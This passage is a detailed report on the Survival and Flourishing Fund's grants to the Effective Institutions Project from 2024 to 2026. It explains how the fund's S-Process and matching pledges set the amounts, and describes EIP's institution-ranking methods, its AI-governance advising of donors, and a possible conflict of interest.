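# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to the Effective Institutions Project

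## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides what to recommend

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) advises a small number of wealthy donors on grants to organisations concerned with the long-term future, most of which work on the risks of artificial intelligence. Its principal donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF recommended grants from Tallinn to the Effective Institutions Project (EIP) in its 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined as a second donor in 2026. The amounts grew from $210,000 in 2024 to about $2.19 million in 2026, part of it conditional. SFF's public list of recommendations goes back to 2019 and has no entry for EIP before 2024.

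EIP is a nonprofit that studies how powerful institutions make decisions and advises donors on where to give. More and more of its work concerns AI governance, meaning the laws, policies, standards and institutions that steer how people develop and use AI. All three entries are for General support, which EIP may spend on any of its work, so they don't show which part attracted the donors. The way SFF arrives at its figures is a better place to look for that information.

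### A fund with other people's money

SFF calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it organises the collecting and judging of applications, and donors decide what to do with the advice. It did have its own money at the start, when the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports research on threats to human survival, gave it about $2 million in 2019 that had come from Tallinn. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and co-founder of BERI, established SFF with Tallinn's support and helped to develop its method of evaluation. Many early entries on the list show SFF's own account as the source of the money, but every entry from 2021 on lists an outside donor, usually Tallinn.

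The account, a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, still exists. The foundation legally owns the money, and SFF advises it where to give. SFF sometimes sends grants through other donor-advised funds, and Survival and Flourishing Corp, which develops the software behind the rounds, handles grants from a separate Initiative Committee. The first round, in the third quarter of 2019, produced six recommendations totaling $880,000. SFF expects donors to distribute $63.64 million in the main round of 2026.

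An entry on the list therefore records a recommendation, which may differ from what was paid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) warns that some recommendations may never become grants, if Tallinn finds them too difficult or slow to complete. Donors can also give more than the recommended amount. In its announcement for the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported that Tallinn had awarded $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the evaluators settled on $223,000 for it. The $1 million replaced the recommended amount, but the public list still shows $223,000.

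### The S-Process

SFF's method is called the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", because software repeatedly simulates what each evaluator would do with a given amount of money as opinions change. The evaluators are called Recommenders, and the donors whose money the round allocates are called Funders. SFF draws up a list of candidate Recommenders with the Funders and invites a panel, which had six members in late 2023 and twelve in 2024 and 2025. Almost every application they consider has already won a Speculation Grant, a faster grant made before the round ends. According to SFF's 2026 application guide, Recommenders must at least skim all of these applications but need not evaluate each in full.

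For each application that a Recommender takes seriously, the Recommender states how much good the next dollar would do. In practice this has meant three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount of money beyond which a further dollar would be worth nothing, and the bend of the curve between those two points. If the curve is a straight line, the first dollar is worth *v* and the useful money runs out at *m*, then after the applicant has received *x* dollars the next one is worth

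*v* × (1 − *x*/*m*).

The units are arbitrary. A Recommender who multiplied every value by ten would get the same allocation, since the software only compares that person's values with one another.

The Recommenders then meet, vote on which applications most need discussion, debate them, and revise their curves until the last meeting, when the inputs become final. Meanwhile, the Funder draws similar curves for the Recommenders, showing how much it values giving each one the next dollar to allocate. The algorithm uses both sets of curves to distribute the money in small steps, which were $1,000 each in past rounds. It cycles through the Recommenders, and each step goes to the applicant that the current Recommender most values funding, given what that applicant has already received. How much money each Recommender allocates depends on the Funder's curves. At the end, the Funder may adjust the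 result by hand.

In a hypothetical example, two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, take turns allocating $200,000 among a laboratory, a law clinic and a journal. The Funder trusts them equally, and each turn allocates $50,000 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Applicant (invented) | Ana's value for the first, second and third $50,000 | Ben's value for the first, second and third $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 8, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
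| Law clinic | 9, 7, 5 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Journal | 0, 0, 0 | 8, 7, 2 |

Ana goes first and picks the laboratory, which she values at 10. Ben picks the journal, which he values at 8. Ana then picks the clinic, at 9, because a second step for the laboratory is worth only 8 to her. Ben picks the journal again, at 7. The journal ends with $100,000, half the budget, although Ana thinks it is worth nothing, and the other two get $50,000 each.

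If Ana and Ben had averaged their values first, the journal would have received nothing. Its first $50,000 has an average value of 4, while the laboratory's first two steps average 8 and 6.5 and the clinic's average 7 and 5.5, and those four steps use up the money. The journal would still get $50,000 if the Funder, because of doubts about Ben, gave Ana three turns and Ben only one. To stop the grant, the Funder would have to give Ben no turns or remove the grant in the final adjustment.

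SFF repeatedly states in its announcements that the system favours what at least one Recommender is excited to fund over what all of them are excited to fund, so the results do not represent the panel's "average" opinion. Recommenders who strongly object to a recommendation can publicly disendorse it by having an asterisk put beside it, but this does not remove the recommendation.

### Tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender

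In 2024 SFF split the panel into three Tracks, each with its own budget. Six Recommenders sat on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. SFF's *S-Process Tracks* defines a free society as one where people can pursue their goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power, and a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts do not avoidably determine people's chances in life. SFF split the panel because it thought that the left and right each tend to champion one of these values, that a bipartisan panel might therefore neglect both, and that each value deserved reviewers who particularly care about it. Applicants may flag their application for the Freedom or Fairness Track, but Recommenders on all three Tracks can evaluate any application that has a Speculation Grant.

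The same round introduced the Synthetic Mean Recommender as a counterweight to a single enthusiastic Recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes it as a simulated evaluator that averages all the Recommenders' curves and uses the result to allocate a separate sum of money. Averaging brings back the problem of units, which is presumably why SFF weights the curves to give each person equal influence. An applicant's total is the sum of what the three Tracks and the Synthetic Mean Recommender allot to it. The Synthetic Mean Recommender accounted for only $1.69 million of the $19.01 million that SFF recommended in 2024, and $3.58 million of the $34.33 million in 2025.

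The amount a Track recommended could differ widely from SFF's estimate. In 2025, SFF expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2–4 million, but its three members recommended $13.99 million, nearly as much as the six on the Main Track. The Fairness Track recommended $1.8 million, below its estimate. SFF remarked that Recommenders had crossed Track boundaries so freely that the distinctions meant less than before. But the amount each Recommender directs depends on the Funder's curves and final adjustments, so Tallinn evidently came to value the Freedom Track's judgement much more than originally planned.

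EIP looks rather like the journal in the example. Its 2024 recommendation came from the Freedom Track alone, as did all but a small part of its 2025 recommendation, and the Synthetic Mean Recommender allotted it nothing in either year. But a zero from the Synthetic Mean Recommender means only that other applicants ranked higher at the margin, not that most Recommenders thought EIP worthless. No Recommender publicly disendorsed EIP in either round, whereas the Charter Cities Institute drew two disendorsements in 2024. Outsiders cannot tell whether one member of the Freedom Track or all three wanted to fund EIP, because SFF publishes totals by Track without the reasons behind them. Some Recommenders also remain anonymous, though each is free to publish their own inputs.

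### What a Recommender made of it

The fullest criticism comes from a Recommender in the second round of 2021, who published a long account of how the panel allocated $9.6 million. The Recommender thought that the curves forced everyone to be concrete, and that the other Recommenders worked hard and tried to be cooperative rather than strategic. But a handful of long meetings, plus many hours of reading and calls with applicants, still seemed too little time for the sums involved.

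One complaint was that the process rewards asking for a lot of money. The formula above shows why. Suppose the budget runs out when the last dollar that a Recommender allocates is worth *c* on that Recommender's scale. An applicant with a straight-line curve then receives

*x* = *m* × (1 − *c*/*v*),

which is proportional to *m*, the most it could usefully spend. With *v* at 10 and *c* at 4, an applicant that needs $200,000 and admits it gets $120,000. If it can make a plausible case for $400,000, it gets $240,000. A Recommender can bend the curve to correct for this, but in the critic's judgement the panel had not corrected for it nearly enough.

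The critic's other complaint was that evaluators favoured insiders, giving too much weight to reputation, acquaintance and familiar kinds of plan. Most of the 2021 money went to groups that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good, although SFF has no formal tie to it. The panel also had more money than it knew how to use well. Any one Recommender given the whole budget would have returned a substantial part of it, so an applicant only needed to persuade someone that funding it was better than nothing.

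Some of this is out of date. SFF now tells applicants that the panel changes with each round and that past funding guarantees nothing, and it set up themed rounds in 2026 partly for causes that earlier rounds had tended to pass over. Money also became scarcer. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) called SFF's funds "ridiculously contested" and presented an experiment meant to push applicants to raise money elsewhere. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), SFF used the Recommenders' curves to simulate distributing another $15 million and found that the panel would have given more money to over fifty applicants. By 2025, being better than nothing was no longer enough, although the 2026 total, more than twice the top of SFF's estimate, may have eased the competition again. The advantage of a large and credible request does not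 depend on how much money is available, because it comes from the shape of the curves.

### What Tallinn wants

The Funder's views affect the S-Process in two ways, through the curves for the Recommenders and through written priorities that SFF gives the Recommenders as guidance. Recommenders may depart from these priorities, and SFF says they sometimes do.

Tallinn wants governments to restrain AI. His proposals include certification of data centres, speed limits, committees with veto power, and a global off-switch. In April 2023 he told Semafor that the best thing governments could do was to cap the computing power developers may use to train new models. He was then an investor in Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and considered it more careful than its rivals, but still thought its new models were too risky. More recently he has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for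 starting inspections in which rival AI laboratories would check one another for security failures before releasing a model.

He has backed these views with large donations. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn (2020) publicly committed to donations for 2020 to 2024 tied to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. His commitment for 2024 came to $42 million, and he gave $51 million.

Most of what Tallinn asks for would need one government, or several together, to adopt and implement it, and an organisation that studies how governments make decisions could plausibly help. The Freedom Track is more directly related to EIP's subject. In 2026 SFF asked its applicants how to avoid "concentrations of authority" in governments, corporations or elsewhere as AI advances. SFF does not publish whether EIP flagged its applications for that Track or whether the Track's Recommenders found EIP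 themselves.

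## The amounts, round by round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list shows $2,780,000 for EIP over three rounds. Of that, $694,000 depends on EIP raising money from other donors. The other $2,086,000 is unconditional, with $1,723,000 from Moskovitz and $363,000 from Tallinn.

| Round | Funder | Recommended | Speculation Grant | Matching Pledge | Listed amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
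| 2024 | Tallinn | $145,000 | $210,000 | none | $210,000 |
| 2025 | Tallinn | $378,000 | $20,000 | $358,000 | $20,000 + $358,000 |
| 2026 | Tallinn | $469,000 | not on the list | $336,000 | $133,000 + $336,000 |
| 2026 | Moskovitz | $1,723,000 | not on the list | none | $1,723,000 |

The columns overlap, so adding across a row would count some money twice. Speculation Grants and Matching Pledges both count towards the recommendation. A Matching Pledge is money that a Funder promises on condition that the recipient raises outside donations.

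### Before 2024

EIP is not listed among the grants from either 2022 round, either 2023 round, or the Initiative Committee in 2024. The four rounds in 2022 and 2023 totaled about $60 million, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

EIP does not appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table of awards for the second round of 2023. The table also includes awards from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with its own evaluators, which organised $9.62 million of the round's total. Tallinn was the largest donor to both programmes. Another column covers the round's other Funder, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

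None of this shows whether EIP applied, because SFF publishes recommendations but not rejections. The Initiative Committee's list is even weaker evidence, since the committee picks recipients without needing applications.

### 2024: a grant larger than the recommendation

EIP's 2024 recommendation was $145,000, all from the Freedom Track, but EIP had already won a Speculation Grant of $210,000. Under SFF's rules, the donor pays only the amount by which a recommendation exceeds the Speculation Grant. EIP's recommendation was smaller than its grant, so EIP was due $210,000 in total.

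The Effective Institutions Project's Speculation Grant funding exceeded its recommendation by $65,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund counted this excess separately, as part of a total of about $850,000 for that round. Six other applicants also received more in Speculation Grants than was recommended for them.

The Freedom Track's recommendation thus added no money, since any figure up to $210,000 would have left EIP with the same amount. Whoever approved the Speculation Grant was evidently more willing to fund EIP than the panel was. Only five Speculation Grants on the 2024 table were larger than EIP's, and most were for $25,000 or less, which was enough to guarantee that the Recommenders could consider the application.

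SFF listed the same situation differently in 2025. The Secure AI Project, an AI policy group, had a Speculation Grant of $520,000 and a recommendation of $383,000 that year, and the list gives the smaller figure. If SFF had done the same in 2024, EIP's entry would be $145,000. Comparing years therefore requires the announcements as well as the list.

### 2025: money that depended on other donors

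The amount recommended for EIP rose to $378,000 in 2025. Main Track recommenders accounted for $22,000 and Freedom Track recommenders for $356,000. Yet the money EIP could count on fell from $210,000 to $20,000, which was again a Speculation Grant. The other $358,000 was a Matching Pledge, a form of funding SFF introduced that year.

An applicant chooses the matching rate, which is the number of dollars the Funder pays for each dollar from outside. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published a rate of 0.25x and a deadline of March 31, 2026, for EIP. At that rate, EIP had to raise $1,432,000 from outside to collect the full $358,000 pledge, four times what it would have needed at the most common rate, 1x. Only three of the other 28 pledge recipients chose a rate that low.

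| Matching rate | Outside donations needed to claim $358,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.25x (EIP's rate) | $1,432,000 |
| 0.5x | $716,000 |
| 1x | $358,000 |
| 2x | $179,000 |

EIP could receive part of the pledge without raising the full sum. At its matching rate, $400,000 in donations would bring in $100,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* sets a minimum payment of $10,000 a quarter, so EIP had to raise at least $40,000 in a quarter to receive a payment. SFF had expected to announce the pledges by the end of September 2025, which gave EIP about six months to raise the money. The public list still shows the full pledge, but not how much EIP raised or Tallinn paid.

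EIP evidently asked for nearly all of its money in conditional form. Each applicant names a baseline amount that it wants as an ordinary grant, and SFF fills that before offering a pledge. SFF then subtracts any Speculation Grant, first from the ordinary grant and then from the pledge. EIP received nothing outside the pledge except its $20,000 Speculation Grant, so its baseline can't have been more than $20,000. Its fundraising target must have been at least $1,432,000, because the largest pledge SFF will offer is the target multiplied by the rate.

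### Why an applicant would choose a low rate

A low rate makes the pledge harder to collect but increases the recommendation. The software first calculates what each applicant would get without matching, and uses the Recommenders' curves to estimate how much good that money would do. It then repeats the estimate with the expected outside donations included. The second estimate divided by the first is the applicant's "leverage multiplier". The software multiplies the Recommenders' curves for that applicant by this number and runs the allocation again.

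An invented case gives an idea of the size of the effect. Take an applicant with a straight-line curve, as in the earlier formula, and *m* = $2 million. The first *x* dollars are together worth

*v* × (*x* − *x*²/2*m*).

Suppose the applicant would get $200,000 without matching, which is worth 190,000*v* under this formula. If the applicant instead takes it all as a pledge at 0.25x and claims every dollar, donors add $800,000, and the resulting $1 million is worth 750,000*v*. The multiplier is 750,000 divided by 190,000, or about 3.9. It falls to about 1.9 at 1x, where donors add only $200,000, and to about 1.5 at 2x.

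The software also accounts for the share of the pledge the applicant is expected to claim. If that share were half in the 0.25x case, the multiplier would fall from 3.9 to 2.3. An applicant still gains from a low rate unless SFF thinks the applicant will raise very little.

SFF justifies the bonus by arguing that a pledge that draws in outside money does more good than the same sum given outright. This is sound if donors give because of the pledge. But SFF also matches donations promised before the announcement, provided the money arrives after it, and donations from people who have never heard of the pledge. Some of the outside money would have come anyway, so the multiplier probably overstates what matching achieves. The bonus also depends on the terms EIP chose, so the rise from $145,000 to $378,000 does not cleanly measure how much the Recommenders' opinion of EIP had improved.

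### What more money would have done

EIP was among the applicants that would have gained in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's simulations of a larger 2025 budget. The panel would have given EIP $40,000 more if it had an extra $5 million to distribute, or $130,000 more, for a total of $508,000, if it had an extra $15 million. For the first $5 million, SFF used the curves that Tallinn had already drawn for the Recommenders. It had no such curves for the remaining $10 million, so it divided that money among the Recommenders in proportion to Tallinn's earlier valuations.

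No donor had promised these amounts. But if an outside donor had given EIP the $130,000 before the deadline, Tallinn would have given a further $32,500 under the Matching Pledge.

EIP received a little under 1% of the simulated money, close to its 1.1% share of the actual recommendations. The Recommenders still saw some use for more money at EIP, but it was not among their top priorities for additional funding.

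### 2026: a second Funder

EIP's total then rose almost sixfold, to $2,192,000. The list shows $133,000 and a Matching Pledge of $336,000 from Tallinn, and $1,723,000 from Moskovitz. Without the pledge, the total is $1,856,000.

Tallinn's part grew by only about a quarter, from $378,000 to $469,000, so the increase came almost entirely from the new Funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects donors to distribute about $29 million more in the 2026 main round than in the 2025 round. At the rate in the simulation, that would have brought EIP roughly $250,000 more, but it got $1.8 million more, so the bigger budget does not explain the increase. This comparison is rough because the applicants and evaluators change from year to year, but either the Recommenders had come to value EIP much more highly or Moskovitz gave more weight to those who already did. He may also have raised the figure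 in the final adjustment.

The public list does not divide amounts by Track, so it is unclear whether the Freedom Track was again EIP's main supporter. The list also does not identify Speculation Grants or matching rates. In 2025, all of the unconditional $20,000 was a Speculation Grant, and some or all of Tallinn's $133,000 may be one too. If SFF kept its 2025 range of matching rates, from 0.25x to 4x, EIP would need between $84,000 and $1,344,000 in outside donations to claim the full $336,000.

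Moskovitz's grant can't count toward that because SFF excludes donations that come directly or indirectly from any Funder in the same round, and he was one. It also came months after the deadline for the 2025 pledge. None of his recommendations on the 2026 list has a matching condition, so his $1,723,000 is the first large sum for EIP that resulted from the Recommenders' evaluations and did not depend on other donors. In the two earlier rounds, all of EIP's unconditional money, $230,000 in total, came through Speculation Grants.

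### Who backed EIP, and why

Two of the Freedom Track's three members were publicly named in both 2024 and 2025: Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and was the critic of the 2021 round, and Nell Watson, a researcher and author on AI ethics. The third was anonymous both years. The tables do not show which of the three backed EIP, or who on the Main Track contributed to the $22,000 in 2025.

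In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) wrote that he had allocated less to EIP in SFF than he would have liked in hindsight. He blamed quirks in how matching worked and his own attempts to adjust his curves for them. He must be referring to the 2025 round, since there were no Matching Pledges in 2024. He did not publish the amounts, but his comment implies that he gave EIP some support. Most likely, he lowered his curve for EIP because he expected the multiplier to raise it again, and lowered it too far. If so, his adjustment offset some of the bonus that EIP gained from its low matching rate.

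His post lists EIP twice, once for its own initiatives and once as an adviser to donors, with high confidence both times. He wrote that he had seen private information about the initiatives and confirmed "some big wins", including helping to improve safety practices at a major AI lab. He thought EIP would plausibly keep achieving a lot for its size. He said its plans centred on AI governance and its wider political and economic setting, especially the danger that power becomes concentrated in few hands or passes unintentionally from people to AI systems. This focus is close to the subject of the Freedom Track.

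He had less basis for his confidence in EIP's advice to donors, because he had not reviewed that work and relied on what he had seen of EIP elsewhere. He also decided not to fund organisations that pass money on to others, and in 2025 gave low priority to work that supports the field indirectly, because he could send SFF's money straight to projects he liked. He therefore probably meant any money he allocated to EIP for its own initiatives, although a General support grant doesn't require EIP to spend it on them.

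The endorsement carries some weight, because Mowshowitz had examined evidence the public has not seen and is willing to criticise SFF's methods. But EIP asked him to keep the details confidential, so readers can't check how large the wins were or how much of the credit belongs to EIP. He was also still short of time, as he had complained in 2021, and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. He left out organisations he considered poor choices for further donations, so his post would not have included a case against EIP. No other Recommender appears to have published reasons for or against funding EIP.

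He put EIP's funding needs in his middle band, meaning that between about $250,000 and $2 million could plausibly cover them. The 2026 recommendations come close to the top of that band without the pledge, and exceed it if EIP claims the full amount. He made his estimate in 2025 and noted then that many applicants were growing fast, so EIP may now be able to use more.

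## What the Effective Institutions Project does

EIP grew out of a working group in the effective altruism movement that wanted large institutions of every kind to make better decisions, and it did not start out as an AI organisation. When Moss, Clayton and Green presented the group's plans in December 2020, they argued that effective altruists had explored this problem far less than established causes such as AI safety and animal welfare. The group had taken its present name by the summer of 2021.

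Ian David Moss founded the Effective Institutions Project (EIP) and was still leading it in 2025. He came from grantmaking rather than AI. According to InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles nonprofits and their donors, Moss had worked since 2004 for foundations and arts organisations, including the Hewlett Foundation and the American Music Center. EIP is a tax-exempt US nonprofit, although its donation page also says that another charity, Nine Muses Foundation, hosts it. The hosting probably dates from before EIP had its own tax status, since Grantable, a database of US tax filings, has no EIP filings from before 2023.

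### Why EIP ranks institutions

EIP starts from the idea that governments, large companies, media outlets and big philanthropic funders affect far more people than they answer to, and that they make mistakes in pursuing their own aims. An institution can therefore do more good by adopting aims that account for everyone its decisions affect, or by getting better at achieving its existing aims.

The second way can backfire, because a ruthless organisation that learns to forecast better may do more damage. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, argued that an institution's aims are therefore a critical consideration. It recommended separating work that improves those aims, or that helps institutions whose aims are already good, from work on neutral tools. EIP accepts the point and tells anyone assessing a plan to estimate the chance that a more skilful institution will serve its own people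 at everyone else's expense.

In *Improving Institutional Decision-Making: Which Institutions?* (2021), the Effective Institutions Project gave two methods for estimating how much good a reform could do. The first is for judging a specific plan, such as a campaign to change a law. The second, which EIP uses for ranking, is for comparing institutions before anyone has a plan.

For long-term risks, the user of the ranking method lists the catastrophes that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The user then estimates the chance *r* of each one over the next century, and the share *s* of that chance that the institution could influence. Two more guesses complete the calculation: the proportion *i* of the institution's contribution to the risk that reform could remove, and the proportion *a* of this benefit that other reformers would achieve anyway. The potential benefit is

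(*r*₁*s*₁ + *r*₂*s*₂ + …) × *i* × (1 − *a*).

EIP's worked example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and oversees food safety.

| Catastrophe | Chance over the next century | Share the FDA could influence | Highest product, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 0.0002% to 3% | 0.1% to 5% | 0.15 |
| Collapse of the food system | 0.005% to 1% | 0.01% to 0.5% | 0.005 |
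| All others | 1% to 16% | 0.001% to 0.1% | 0.016 |

The last column adds up to 0.171 percentage points, or about a 1-in-600 chance that the FDA's actions decide humanity's future. EIP thought 1 in 10,000 was more plausible. It guessed that reform could remove 60% of the FDA's contribution and that other people would achieve half of that reduction anyway. The benefit is therefore at most 0.171 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.05 percentage points.

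EIP gave 0.0001 to 0.001 percentage points as the more likely range, which doesn't follow from its inputs. A 1-in-10,000 chance is 0.01 percentage points, and multiplying that by 0.6 and 0.5 gives 0.003, three times the top of the range. This error hardly matters compared with the uncertainty in the inputs, since the highest estimate of pandemic risk is 15,000 times the lowest. EIP called the result a rough upper bound. The ranking method also leaves out the chance that a reform does harm, which EIP considers only when it has a specific plan to judge.

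EIP measures benefits over the next ten years in wellbeing-adjusted life years (WELLBYs), which combine how long people live with how satisfied they are. The user estimates how many WELLBYs depend on the institution's decisions in ordinary and in extreme years, and how far reform would move its performance from the worst possible towards the best. The user again subtracts what others would achieve anyway.

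EIP tested its method for assessing specific plans on a Zürich ballot initiative, launched in 2016, that roughly doubled the city's development aid budget to about $8 million a year and required the city to consider evidence of cost-effectiveness. The campaign cost about $220,000. EIP's median estimate was 1,600 WELLBYs for every $100,000 spent, which is more than the 400 for giving cash to poor people but less than the 4,000 for preventing malaria. EIP used the 9% chance of success that the campaign's backers gave it beforehand, although voters approved a modified version in 2019.

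### How the ranking led to AI

The Effective Institutions Project applied the ranking method more widely in a 2022 landscape analysis. It compiled a list of 1,207 institutions, counted which ones had members on global commissions, and asked 92 experts to name the most powerful or influential institutions in the world, of whom 30 replied. From these results, EIP chose 77 institutions and completed profiles of 41, which it compared in a model with more than 1,700 variables.

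Seven institutions made the top ten for both near-term wellbeing and long-term risk: Amazon, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party, the Executive Office of the US President and the US National Security Council. On each measure, the top ten accounted for about 70% of the estimated benefit. EIP calculated that $100 million a year spent on well-designed reforms could do as much good as saving 4–30 million lives over a decade, or remove up to a tenth of all existential risk over a century. It asked readers not to take these numbers literally.

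The whole exercise took only 250 to 300 hours, or six to seven hours for each institution profiled. The finding that a few institutions offer most of the benefit also partly reflects how EIP selected them. EIP asked experts which institutions were powerful, not which were open to reform, and modelled only those on the short list. A minor institution that would be easy to change was therefore unlikely to be modelled.

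Still, the ranking gave EIP a reason to concentrate on AI. Nearly all of the seven would be central to developing or governing advanced AI, and this largely determined the long-term results. The list is now dated in some respects. Anthropic, for example, is not among the thirteen institutions that ranked highest on at least one measure.

In a message apparently written in 2024 and included in Founders Pledge's *Effective Institutions Project's work on AI governance*, EIP said that AI governance had been a core focus since 2021 and by then took up most of its resources. The early publications suggest a more gradual change. In the 2021 post, AI comes up mainly as one of several existential risks, and in the FDA example as something the agency might increasingly have to regulate.

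### Funds, guides and advice

In late 2022 the Effective Institutions Project launched the EIP Innovation Fund, a pilot funded by SoGive Grants and a private donor. To qualify, a project had to aim to change how at least one important institution acts. EIP favoured projects that would have an enormous effect if they worked and that clearly explained how they would change an institution's behaviour. Its example of a vague plan was paying for fellowships so that academics could write about an industry's problems. A clearer plan would bring the companies together and use a proven negotiation technique to get them to sign an agreement.

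By the launch, EIP had found nearly 200 opportunities and made preliminary evaluations of 45. It planned to choose about equal numbers from inside, near and outside effective altruism, and to balance near-term and long-term work. It also planned to keep some recommendations confidential because institutional reform can require discretion. No list of the fund's grants appears to be public. Grantable's data show that EIP made two grants in 2024, totaling $42,000, but not whether they came from the fund. EIP had said from the start that its best opportunities could use many times the money it controlled, and that it would refer them to other donors.

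Advising donors has become a large part of EIP's AI work. EIP wrote *A Funder's Guide to AI Governance*, which InfluenceWatch dates to September 2023. It then ran a workshop for AI funders with the forecasting platform Metaculus and the AI Objectives Institute, and planned a six-session course for donors with Forward Global. It also commissioned research on how the 2024 elections might affect US policy on AI. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, gave EIP a two-year grant for fundraising, philanthropic advising, research and outreach on AI governance.

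EIP's other AI work tries to influence institutions more directly. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, says this work includes introductions between AI companies and safety researchers, efforts to build coalitions across rival camps in AI policy, and reports by credible insiders on what institutions should change. EIP also commissions reports on how particular institutions could respond better to AI. Founders Pledge gives the example of the National Security Council, one of the top seven institutions in the 2022 ranking.

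Some of EIP's work has little to do with AI. The Packard Foundation's *Effective Institutions Project Inc* records a 2024 grant for a project called Revitalizing American Governance, made under the foundation's programme on democracy, rights and governance. EIP does not appear to have published recommendations from the project.

The newer-looking of EIP's two funds is for AI alone. Effective Institutions Project's *The Foundation Layer Fund* names Tyler John, EIP's Senior AI Program Officer, as its manager, and directs grants to five areas:

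- alignment science, to make AI follow instructions reliably
- technology to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading and to check that countries comply with treaties
- defences against pandemics that AI makes possible
- ways to avoid concentration of power, including audits of AI models, human oversight, AI that helps people coordinate, and the design of economic mechanisms
- talent and infrastructure for the other four

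The fund's strategy comes from *The Foundation Layer*, a donor's guide to the transition to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do intellectual work at least as well as people). This strategy differs greatly from EIP's original theory. Much alignment science and pandemic defence would not have qualified for the Innovation Fund, because it can succeed without any particular institution changing its decisions. The fourth area is closer to EIP's older work and to the interests of SFF's Freedom Track.

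### Access to SFF's applications

In May 2025 SFF began sharing its applicants' proposals with EIP, so that a single application could reach both organisations' donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2025) said that EIP would make independent decisions by its own criteria and contact the applicants it wanted to fund. EIP agreed to keep the applications confidential to the people directly involved in its review. It expected to recommend $5–15 million to SFF applicants that year, mainly to reduce risks from AI, though it also welcomed proposals on global health, peace and security, democracy, and government capacity.

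That is 15% to 44% of what SFF recommended in 2025. EIP had only about $1.3 million in assets at the end of 2024, so it must have expected nearly all the money to come from donors it advised. Neither organisation appears to have published what EIP later recommended, and it is unclear whether the total reached even the lower figure.

EIP was also an applicant in SFF's 2025 round. It could therefore read its competitors' confidential plans while SFF's Recommenders were choosing between them and EIP. The other applicants had reason to stay on good terms with an organisation that might send them money, so a Recommender who asked them about EIP might not have got a frank answer. The Recommenders may also have favoured EIP because it was bringing new donors to projects they liked.

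The Matching Pledge was a further complication because EIP had to raise outside money to collect it, and the donors it advised were obvious people to ask. If EIP had asked them, it would have been competing for their money with the applicants it was assessing for them. Advisers who depend on donations often face this difficulty, but EIP also had its competitors' applications.

EIP probably submitted its own application before it saw those of other organisations, because applications were due on May 2 and SFF's terms for the arrangement date from May 8. The Recommenders, not EIP, judged EIP's application. But EIP applied again in 2026, when it could have already read a year's worth of other organisations' proposals. SFF's terms do not mention that EIP might itself be an applicant, or require the people who review applications at EIP to stay out of its own fundraising, though a rule on this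 would have been easy to write. Neither organisation seems to have responded publicly to the possible conflict. There is no sign that EIP misused what it read.

### Evidence of results

EIP does not appear to have published a list of the grants that donors made on its advice, or their total value. Its most impressive public figure is the hundreds of millions of dollars that participants in the workshop for AI funders planned to distribute for AI research and advocacy in 2024. This suggests that wealthy donors take EIP seriously, but the participants already had those plans when they arrived, and EIP did not identify any grant that the workshop changed.

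The fullest public assessment of EIP by another organisation is Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI*, which recommends EIP as one of four promising organisations, alongside the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Institute for Law and AI, and FAR AI. Founders Pledge thought EIP could influence major AI companies and governments, and could connect people whose political differences usually keep them from cooperating. It also knew of no other organisation trying to bring large mainstream donors into AI funding and get the separate groups of funders to talk to one another. More money would let EIP hire staff and work with more institutions.

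Founders Pledge expected more institutions to matter for AI as computing power became cheaper and companies' models leaked. This is in some tension with EIP's theory, because in 2022 EIP had found most of the benefit in about ten institutions. If Founders Pledge was right, donors would need more help identifying which institutions matter, but changing any one of them would achieve less.

The case for EIP is mostly about its potential. Founders Pledge gives no measured results and states no reservations, and it doesn't mention how hard it is to know what an adviser's clients would have done without the advice. InfluenceWatch lists Founders Pledge among EIP's partners, along with Open Philanthropy, Metaculus and SoGive, so it is not a complete outsider.

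The best outside evidence is still the private information that Mowshowitz saw as a Recommender. He points readers to Founders Pledge for the work EIP can discuss openly, but Founders Pledge does not mention the improved safety practices at an AI lab that he credited partly to EIP. On EIP's advice to donors, he had only EIP's own report that it was advising several major ones.

SFF's contribution to any of this is even harder to determine, because all of its grants are for general support. EIP published the framework, the ranking and the guide for funders, and launched the Innovation Fund, before it received its first SFF money in 2024. The application-sharing agreement came afterwards. EIP's donation page lists no start date for the Foundation Layer Fund.

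Impala, a database of nonprofit finances, lists revenue of $1.7 million and spending of $728,000 for EIP, apparently for 2024. SFF's $210,000 that year would have been about an eighth of the revenue. EIP had a surplus of almost $1 million, so it could probably have done much the same work without SFF's money. The 2026 recommendations are large enough to change what EIP does, since the unconditional part alone is about two and a half times what EIP spent in 2024.

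## How large the grants are beside other governance funding

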